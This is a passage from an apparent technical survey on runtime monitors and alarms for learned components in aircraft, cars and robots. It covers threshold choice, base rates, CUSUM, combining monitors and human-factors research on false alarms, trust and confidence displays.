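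Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Breaking off an approach takes the same time and fuel whether or not the alarm was justified. If breaking off costs 1 and a missed failure costs 3, a justified alarm saves only 2, so the threshold should be 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The simple formula gives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, which is too low. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the two thresholds are nearly the same.

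The rule requires a calibrated probability, which many scores do not provide. When only the ranking is reliable, engineers can try different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost (Ling and Sheng, 2008, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*).

Even a well-calibrated probe can overstate the chance of failure if failures are rarer in service than in its training data. The SAFE probe for robots, for example, was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures on the real arm. Suppose a probe trained this way outputs 0.9, which means the odds of failure are 9 to 1. If only 1 case in 1,000 fails in service, Elkan's correction multiplies those odds by 1/999, giving a failure probability of 0.9%. That is just below the 1% threshold, so the alarm should sound only when the probe's output exceeds about 0.91. The correction assumes that failures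 have become rarer but otherwise look the same.

The choice of monitor can also depend on the relative costs of false alarms and missed faults. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares detectors that watch equipment for faults. The proposed detector had a lower cost from errors than one strong rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed stretch of faulty data. This calculation counts the cost of each stretch separately, but according to the study, the cost in practice also depends on how early the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about the same fault add anything.

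### Rare failures, frequent alarms

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

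Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even with a sensitive system and a low false-alarm rate, most of the warnings will be false. Drivers dislike such warnings.

The monitor in the example may still be worth having. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 100, the 100 bad cases do 10,000 units of harm without the monitor. With it, five misses and 4,995 false alarms do 5,495. The monitor reduces total harm as long as a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. This assumes that people respond to the thousandth alarm as they did to the first.

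Even with the best threshold, a monitor can miss most failures and raise mostly false alarms. For the bell curves above, with 1 failure in 1,000 cases and a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold is 2.15. The monitor then flags 1.6% of working cases and detects 44% of failures, and only 2.7% of its alarms are true. Improving both the detection rate and the share of true alarms requires a better score. The failure rate and the cost of a miss affect the threshold in the same way, as Ling and Sheng note, so underestimating the failure rate by half has the same effect as halving the cost of a miss.

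When bad cases are common in the test set, the share of alarms that are correct can be higher in testing than in use. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors for a Renault system that classifies photographs of welds. An independent laboratory tested them on 11,000 images and found that they detected 90–100% of blurred, dark or overexposed pictures, and that 68–79% of alarms were correct. That second figure would be lower on a production line where such pictures are rare. The laboratory also counted an alarm as correct if the picture was degraded, even if the classifier had labelled it correctly.

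A camera running at 10 frames a second creates 36,000 chances an hour for a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 false alarms an hour. For one false alarm every ten hours, the rate would have to be 1 in 360,000 frames.

Counting frames also doesn't measure whether an alarm was useful. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, plots unnecessary alerts against collisions, using models of the sensors, the vehicle and the human response. A correct warning does not improve this curve if it comes too late for the driver to brake.

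### Waiting for more evidence

In a well-designed system, one wrong output seldom causes an accident. Kaakai and Raffi explain that in industrial practice, designers remove any single point of failure, so the danger comes mainly from a component that keeps failing. That makes it reasonable to wait for several bad frames before raising an alarm.

A persistence rule requires a fixed number of high scores in a row before the alarm sounds. If 0.1% of good frames exceed the threshold, independently of each other, three in a row occur about once in a billion frames. At 10 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every three years.

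Real frames are far from independent, because glare that raises one score is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the same 0.1% of frames exceed the threshold, but each frame that does has a 90% chance of being followed by another. High scores then come in bursts of ten frames on average, and 3.6 bursts begin every hour. Since 81% of them last at least three frames, the rule raises about three false alarms an hour. Multiplying the rates for single frames underestimates this by a factor of about 80,000. Engineers should instead measure the false alarm rate by running the whole rule on long recordings and counting the alarms.

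The rule also delays true alarms by at least 0.2 seconds, because it requires three frames instead of one. If a failing component produces a high score in only half of the frames, at random, the average wait rises from 2 frames to 14.

Hysteresis uses one threshold to start an alarm and a lower one to end it. With a single threshold of 0.80, the scores 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.78 start two alarms, but if the alarm ends only when the score falls below 0.70, they start one. Hysteresis doesn't delay the start of an alarm, but it makes the alarm last longer after conditions return to normal, and it doesn't prevent the first false alarm.

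A moving average smooths the score itself. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a robot walk. For faults of medium severity, averaging the score of the paper's own detector over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC by 0.040, about four times the gain from including the agent's actions in the model. However, averaging can delay the alarm. If the score jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there, a 20-step average takes ten steps to reach a threshold of 1.5.

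Scores can also drift when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones in clean runs, eight of 15 detectors appeared to find a fault. They correct for this by comparing each score with the normal range for that step. In an earlier evaluation, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the test compared faulty and clean runs at the same time step. A landing system would need a similar correction, because the runway fills more of the picture as the aircraft descends.

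### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far the scores exceed an allowance k and never falls below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the score of frame t, and the alarm sounds when C_t reaches a threshold h. The table uses k = 1 and h = 4.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
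| Sum | 0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The isolated spike in frame 2 fades within three frames, while the smaller but lasting rise from frame 6 triggers the alarm in frame 9. A plain threshold of 3 would trigger an alarm for the spike but not for the rise. A rule requiring three consecutive frames above 2 would also trigger the alarm in frame 9, but a dip to 1.9 in frame 8 would restart its count. With the same dip, the cumulative sum would still reach 4.4 and trigger the alarm on time.

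If the score settles at a level m, the delay is roughly h / (m − k) frames, so doubling h doubles the delay. When frames are independent, false alarms become exponentially rarer as h increases, which makes the added delay well worth accepting. The trade-off is less favorable when frames are correlated.

The classical version adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at each step. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) cites the theory that this minimizes the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The standard proof requires independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues apply the method to the errors of a model that predicts where neighbouring vehicles will go. A car can measure such an error only after the neighbour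 has moved, so the alarm comes later than a count of samples suggests.

One threshold may not suit every kind of driving. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives each driving mode its own threshold. This shortened the detection delay compared with one global cumulative sum, at the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

### A false-alarm budget for an off-road robot

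Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, built an alarm for a wheeled robot that drives over rough ground. Three annotators watched recordings and marked the moment when continuing became unsafe, which came before the human operator took over. A small network learned to predict that moment from camera images, and a cumulative sum turns its predictions into alarms. The sum resets to zero after each alarm.

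At each new site, the robot first makes a short warm-up drive. The software measures the normal level and spread of the score, then sets h to the smallest value that would have kept alarms within a chosen limit, which was ten false alarms an hour in the tests. At five sites absent from the training data, the system detected 85 of 142 hazardous events. The best of nine alternatives, tuned to the same limit, detected 26.

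The lead is large, but the tests were unusually favourable to any alarm. The sites had 142 events in only about 205 minutes of normal driving, so ten false alarms an hour would be about 34 in total, and most alarms would be true. On a route with one hazard in ten hours, the same performance would give more than 150 false alarms for each true one. At three sites, which account for 81 of the events, a person drove the robot by remote control, and Kang and Seo reconstructed the planned path from where the robot later went. That information would not be available to an alarm during the drive. A short warm-up drive also provides little evidence for setting a strict limit on false alarms, since an hour of driving can hardly show whether a threshold produces one false alarm a day.

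### Combining monitors

The simplest way to combine monitors is to reject an input if any of them raises an alarm. If three independent monitors each detect 95% of failures with 5% false alarms, this rule detects 99.99% of failures but also raises false alarms on 14.3% of good inputs. If two of the three must agree, detection is still 99.3% and false alarms fall to 0.7%. Voting works well when the monitors detect the same problem, but it can suppress correct alarms when each detects a different one. For example, the position sensors would outvote the only monitor that detects fog.

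Dario and colleagues used the "any alarm" rule in their runway experiment, published in 2026. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic landing images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Two monitors ran before the detector. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach cone, and the other checked the four image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and edges). A third ran afterward and compared the detector's internal values with boxes enclosing the values from correct detections.

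A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, a stricter requirement than the usual 50%. Three measures, each a share of *all* images, describe the result:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the detector was wrong and a monitor rejected the image.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the detector was wrong and every monitor accepted the image.
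- **Availability cost** is the share on which the detector was right but a monitor rejected the image.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of rejections that were warranted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Warranted rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
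| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal states | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Cone and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Cone and internal states | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Image properties and internal states | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

All three together stopped almost half of the errors, or 9.7 percentage points, but they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped 8.2 percentage points. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The internal-state monitor alone brought this figure to 18.1% while rejecting only 10.6% of the images.

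Dario and colleagues take the rising safety gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The monitors do have little overlap. Together they caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% or so that three unrelated monitors with the same individual detection rates would catch. But monitors can be unrelated and still weak, and the first two were barely better than chance on these images.

If a missed error counts 100 times as much as a needless rejection, the average loss per image is 20.2 units without monitors, 10.8 with all three, and 0.8 if every image is rejected. Rejecting every image becomes better than using the detector with all three monitors once a missed error counts about five times as much as a needless rejection. The strict definition of an error somewhat exaggerates the danger, since a slightly misplaced box may be harmless. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that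 the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, they damaged the test images in five ways at three strengths each. The position data stayed the same, so the approach-cone check could not detect the damage. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of all images.

| Damage | Detector errors | Errors left by image check | Correct answers it rejected | Errors left by internal-state monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
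|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |
| Defocus, medium | 42.1 | 0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

In six of the 15 conditions, the image check let no errors through, but only because it rejected all or nearly all of the images. Rejection was the right decision for most images under strong noise, but under mild noise the check rejected more than two correct answers for every error. The internal-state monitor missed at least 66% of the errors in every condition, and about 94% under strong noise, although it was the most selective of the three on clean images.

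Dario and colleagues judged each image by itself. A persistence rule might remove rejections that last only a frame or two. It would remove few of the rejections that occur when an aircraft flies slightly outside the cone or through harmless haze, because those conditions last for many frames.

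## How people respond to false alarms and misses

People change how they respond to a monitor as they learn how often it is wrong. After many false alarms, they may respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. After several misses, they may keep checking the system themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

### Compliance and reliance

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) proposed that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking when it is silent. For example, a pilot complies with a landing monitor by breaking off the approach when it sounds an alarm, and relies on it by not comparing the runway box with the view outside while it is quiet.

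In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer developed the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, and analysed how people ought to respond. They should decide whether to act on an alarm based on the share of alarms that are true, and whether to check during silence based on the share of silences that are safe. If people behave this way, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

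Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction in an experiment that also appeared in a 2007 journal article. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the reading left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

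Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a gauge failure. The researchers told participants whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. In the table, d′ measures how well participants distinguished failures from normal trials. Guessing gives 0, and higher values are better.

| Aid | False alarms | Misses | Tracking error | Detection (d′) | Response time to failures |
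|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 98 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 243 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 182 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

(The original text gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, but that would contradict its claim that the perfect aid may have improved tracking.)

Misses had the predicted effect. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce their compliance. But they tracked the target less well because they also had to watch the gauge, which let them catch 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

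False alarms reduced compliance, as predicted. Participants whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Those with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds. Participants still agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so participants had no need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet their tracking was much worse than with the perfect aid, even though the researchers measured tracking only before any failure or alarm in each trial. The difference remained in trials where the aid stayed silent throughout.

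Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their results support this for the gauge task, but tracking performance did not differ statistically significantly between the two imperfect aids.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole aid because people notice them more easily than misses, or that frequent sounds may disrupt the other task. Participants may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The researchers doubt this last explanation because it should have made responses faster. But the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, so looking early would have been reasonable. An aid with fewer alarms might not have had this effect.

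### Evidence for and against the separation

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment that recorded where participants looked during simulated drone flights. An aid prone to misses drew their gaze away from a ground-surveillance task, while an aid prone to false alarms made them slower to shift attention to the gauges after an alert. Both results fit the theory. However, Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms in the 2005 study also drew attention to the gauges and away from other tasks.

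Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), found an advantage to an alert that produces more false alarms than misses. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. One group of 12 had an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another 12 had an alert with four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about 10% lower. They responded to conflicts about a second more slowly, but only when the tracking task was easy.

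The two experiments conflict less than they seem. In the traffic experiment, the share of alerts that were true fell only from 78% to about 70%, while the share of silent periods that were safe rose from 71% to over 80%. The second group therefore had almost as much reason to comply with the alert and somewhat more reason to rely on it. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much, and they warn against assuming the same benefit when most alerts are false.

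*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 participants, in five conditions, adapted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how often each was correct. It also describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, in which a small change in the accuracy of silences altered behaviour strongly, while changes in the accuracy of alarms had less effect. The 2010 result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses.

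Compliance and reliance are useful to measure separately, but designers can't assume that false alarms affect only compliance. Asking people how much they trust a monitor isn't enough, since they might trust it when it sounds an alarm but not when it doesn't. A test should record how quickly they respond to true alarms and how often they check when there is no alarm.

### When an aid is worse than none

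Designers often cite 70% reliability as the point below which an aid is supposed to do more harm than good. This figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how Wickens and Dixon obtained the figure and repeats their analysis with a different method.

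Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an aid. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They also gave a few scores of ±2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

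Rein and colleagues used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, d, as the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. Their fitted line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the effects. For example, an aid with 67% reliability greatly improved performance on an artificial search task (d = 3.23), while the false-alarm-prone aid of Dixon and colleagues, at 60%, greatly reduced it (d = −2.23 on one measure).

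Only two of the 12 studies, one of them the gauge experiment, found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them the data would give no crossing point. The 70% figure is therefore weak support for a design rule, especially in a different kind of work. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relation between an aid's benefit and the share of its alarms that were true.

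The benefit of an aid also depends on how well people use it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability helped people detect signals. But they note that in other recent studies, people using an aid performed well below the best level possible with it.

### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

A person who ignores an alarm may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose ignoring a true alarm costs 50 units, acting on a false one costs 10, and a check that always reveals the truth costs 3. If q is the probability that the alarm is true, the expected costs are:

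- 50q for ignoring it
- 10(1 − q) for acting without a check
- 3 for checking first

Ignoring an alarm minimizes expected loss when q, the chance that the alarm is true, is below 6%, and acting without a check does so when q is above 70%. Between those values, the person should check. If a busy period doubles the loss from checking to 6 units, ignoring becomes the best choice whenever q is below 12%. A person may therefore be right to ignore an alarm when busy that they would be right to check at a quieter time.

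Schuler combined the results of several studies and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was true, and checked more often when the aid was less accurate. In Schuler's own experiment, participants moved over time towards a theoretical best strategy, which still needs to be validated.

In a pattern called probability matching, people follow an aid about as often as it is correct. If 75% of alarms are true, they respond to about 75% of them. If they choose which alarms to answer at random, they will be right in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, compared with 75% if they answered every alarm. But the response rate alone can't show whether people are using the alarm well. A person who can tell some true alarms from false ones may also respond to 75% of them and be right far more often. An average response rate of 75% could also come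 from a group in which three quarters of the people answer every alarm and the rest answer none.

People can also respond to warnings too often. Meyer found that participants only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to non-valid ones throughout the experiment.

People can also be slow to adjust when an aid's reliability changes. Schuler describes a 2022 study by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid's reliability changed between 55% and 95%. Participants increased their use of the aid slowly when reliability rose and reduced it more sharply when reliability fell. Slow adjustment is a problem for monitors of unfamiliar conditions because the share of true alarms can change with the conditions. If nearly all alarms in clear weather are false, a pilot may reasonably learn to ignore them. The first alarm in fog may be much more likely to be true, but the pilot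 has only learned how to respond to alarms in clear weather.

### Rare events at work

Failures were common in these experiments, partly because researchers need enough of them to measure a response. In the gauge experiment, a failure occurred in every second trial, and a red or green screen then showed participants whether they had been right. Even the aid prone to false alarms gave more true alarms (40) than false ones (32). In the earlier example of a monitor for failures that affect 1 case in 1,000, a person would see about 53 false alarms for each true one.

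People may also get much poorer feedback at work than in the experiments. A false alarm is often obvious once someone checks it, but a miss may go unnoticed if it does no visible harm. People could then lose confidence in the alarms while still relying too much on the absence of an alarm. The experiments provide little evidence about this situation, because participants quickly learned about both kinds of error.

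The FAA's Conflict Probe, an alerting tool used by American air traffic controllers, shows how hard it is to apply laboratory figures to real work. It predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally thought it gave too many false or nuisance alerts. The FAA wanted to add the alerts to the radar controller's display, but there was concern that they would be too distracting.

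To measure the tool's accuracy, engineers took recorded air traffic from the Washington area and shifted the flight times to create conflicts. They counted a conflict when two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The test included about 17,000 encounters, meaning pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet.

The Conflict Probe seemed good enough or not depending on how many harmless encounters the researchers counted. With the same alerts, its reliability exceeded 72%, the upper end of their estimate for the crossing point, if they counted all the encounters in which it was correctly silent, and fell below 39%, the lower end, if they counted none. A camera monitor has the same problem, because hours of easy driving would raise its reliability without making any alarm more useful.

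In hospitals, decision-support software can alert staff to possible problems with a patient's care. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed research on alert fatigue, which they define as dismissing alerts because there are too many or because they are irrelevant. They note that people often cite alert fatigue as a barrier to using such software.

A hospital would have to review the dismissed alerts to learn whether dismissing them did harm, because the number of dismissals alone doesn't measure it. Suppose staff dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts. If all 900 were irrelevant, the staff were right each time, and the software should produce fewer alerts. If 20 of the 900 were warranted, the staff missed 20 chances to help a patient. The hospital would also need to count the problems for which the software gave no alert.

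False alarms in practice may also follow a pattern. In the traffic experiment, the errors occurred at random, so pilots could not learn when to expect them. A camera monitor might raise a false alarm every evening on the same sunlit road. A driver could learn to ignore it there and still respond elsewhere, which would limit the cry-wolf effect. But the driver would probably also ignore a true alarm on that road.

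### Alarms with more than one level

One remedy is to grade alarms by likelihood, so that people can respond quickly to probable failures and take more time over doubtful ones. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the study, graded alarms did not affect a tracking task that participants did at the same time, but they improved performance on the task the alarms supported when tracking was difficult. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that likelihood information improved accuracy in a visual search, but participants had no other task.

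Wickens and Colcombe also tested graded alerts on their student pilots. A red border or the words "conflict conflict" meant a likely conflict, and an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" meant a possible one. The graded alerts gave no general benefit. In the group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, they increased tracking error by about 7%. In the group with more false alarms, they made pilots less accurate when tracking was difficult.

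The grades may have added too little information. In the published counts for the group with more false alarms, 71% of the most serious (red) graded alerts were true, compared with 72% of the ungraded alerts. Half of the amber alerts were true. Pilots had to learn another signal but had no more reason to trust the red alert than the ungraded one. The result doesn't rule out graded alarms, but engineers should check that the top level is clearly more reliable than the single alarm it replaces.

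Another option is to tell people the odds in advance. In Schuler's research, participants who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. This could be more useful where true alarms are rare, since people then learn very slowly from experience. The figures would have to come from where the system is used, because failures may be rarer there than in tests.

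Spoken alerts can work better than visual ones, but they are most useful when false alarms are rare. With equal numbers of false alarms and misses, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots detected conflicts better with spoken alerts than with visual ones (a d′ of 2.14 compared with 1.37), and their tracking was no worse. With more false alarms, the advantage almost disappeared and spoken alerts seemed to disrupt tracking slightly, though the evidence for that was weak.

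### Letting people check

Giving people access to the data behind an alarm can greatly reduce the number of alarms they ignore. Schuler describes four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, in which participants monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across conditions.

Participants ignored many alarms when few were true and they couldn't check them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But when the other task became more demanding, they ignored alarms again. Checking therefore helps most when people have time for it, and a pilot on final approach may not.

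The data must also show whether the alarm is true. In the gauge experiment, participants could work out the answer from the gauge, though they found it difficult. When a monitor of a camera network alerts a driver, the driver may look up and see an ordinary road. The view doesn't show whether the network has missed a pedestrian or misjudged a distance, so the driver may wrongly dismiss the alarm as false. To check the alarm, the driver would also need to see what the network had detected and compare it with the road.

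## Showing competence to people who supervise a running system

A competence indicator is a display of how well a system is likely to do its task under current conditions. Most indicators stay visible while the system works normally, so a driver, pilot or robot operator can see a problem developing before any alarm sounds.

People can own a system without knowing its limits. In an NHTSA study of early users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, only two participants understood that their car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. In its 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA also raised the possibility that drivers in the nine low-visibility crashes did not know that conditions had impaired the system.

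### What a display can show

| Information | Example | Monitor output needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system has crossed a limit | A warning light for poor visibility | Any score with a threshold |
| How close the limit is | A marker that moves towards a line | A measured condition with a known limit, such as altitude |
| How confident the system is | A percentage or a row of bars | A calibrated probability |
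| Why the system is in difficulty | "Camera blinded by the sun" | Separate monitors for separate causes |
| How likely the task is to succeed | "Good confidence in reaching the goal" | A prediction for the whole task, from simulations or past attempts |

A system can use an input's distance from the training data to turn on a warning light, but should not display that distance as a measure of confidence. Drivers would not know how to interpret a squared Mahalanobis distance of 40, and it does not indicate twice the danger of a distance of 20. Engineers could use labelled examples to convert distances into error rates, but those rates would hold only in conditions like those of the examples. Disagreement within an ensemble does not identify the cause of a problem, whereas a check on image brightness can support a specific message about it.

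The possible causes of a system's failures are worth showing to the people who supervise it. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people relied on an automated aid more appropriately once they knew why it could fail.

Turning a confidence score into a colour discards information. Suppose a display is green above 90% confidence, amber from 60% to 90%, and red below 60%. A fall from 89% to 61% more than triples the chance of error without changing the colour, while a fall from 91% to 89% turns green to amber. The colour also does not show how fast confidence is falling.

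Colours are easy to read. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed videos of automated driving to 280 people in one online study and 238 in another, and colour conveyed uncertainty best. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, found that people consistently ordered colour hues and animations from low to high uncertainty. Neither result shows that a coloured display helps drivers take control of the car.

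### Changing confidence for pilots in icing

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and pilots must respond quickly. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an icing aid based on a neural network. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence.

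Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

An aid's overall accuracy does not show a pilot when to overrule it. Suppose an aid chooses between two responses and is right 95% of the time in familiar icing and 45% of the time in unfamiliar icing, and the two conditions are equally common. A pilot who knows only the 70% average should always follow the aid, but one who sees its accuracy in the current conditions can choose the other response in unfamiliar icing and be right 75% of the time overall. This gain is modest, so the pilot's readiness to reverse a failing response may matter more.

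### Showing how close a limit is

Seppelt and Lee tested 24 drivers in a simulator. The cruise control could brake at up to 0.28 g, so it could not keep its 1.5-second gap when the car ahead braked much harder. One group had a display with a yellow shape that moved down as the gap shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the closing speed rose. Dashed lines marked the 1.5-second gap and the braking limit, but nobody told the drivers what the lines meant.

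In heavy traffic, drivers with the display braked about equally fast in mild and severe failures, while those without it reacted more slowly as the failures got worse. The drivers without the display also had five collisions, and those with it had none. The braking data are more convincing than the collision data. The published test gives p = 0.025 for the collisions, but all five would fall in the same group by luck about one time in 16, and the evidence is weaker still if one driver had several of them.

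The display also led some drivers to switch the system off earlier. One cluster of 11 interventions came before the hardest braking, and drivers with the display made nine of them. However, the share of all interventions that were safe did not differ significantly between the groups.

In rain, the display did not measurably improve drivers' responses to failures. The radar lost the car ahead for up to five seconds at a time, and the shape froze until the signal returned. The shape also faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, to show that the information was less reliable. Seppelt and Lee conclude that the fading, a general sign of risk, masked the freezing, which was the sign of an actual failure. Drivers also tended to switch the cruise control off in rain, which left few failures to study.

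A learned component rarely has a limit as definite as 0.28 g. Engineers can mark the altitude or speed limits of the operational design domain (ODD) on a display, but these do not show whether the network will recognise the object ahead.

### Confidence displays in automated driving

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed. They were also more aware that the system could fail, yet trusted it more.

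In another 2013 experiment, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues displayed uncertainty to drivers as seven bars. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the bars spent longer on other tasks but took control faster than drivers who did not.

Kunze and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with 34 drivers. A simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that ran at 50 beats a minute in clear air and rose to 140 as the fog thickened. After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, a takeover request gave drivers seven seconds to avoid a stopped vehicle.

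| Average result | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The display improved time to collision by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.77) and sideways acceleration by more (d = 0.96). The difference in time to first input was not statistically significant, so takeovers were safer but not clearly earlier. Drivers who had the display were probably better prepared. The share of time they spent looking at the road was 22 percentage points higher in the thick fog than in the clear stretch just before it, while the other group's share hardly changed.

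The drivers with the heartbeat also reported less trust as the fog thickened, while those without it reported about the same trust throughout, although they could see the fog through the windscreen. Trust that falls when the system becomes less capable is more appropriate, even if the average stays the same. Drivers can trust a system too much, so the higher average trust in Beller and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret by itself.

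### Robots that predict their own success

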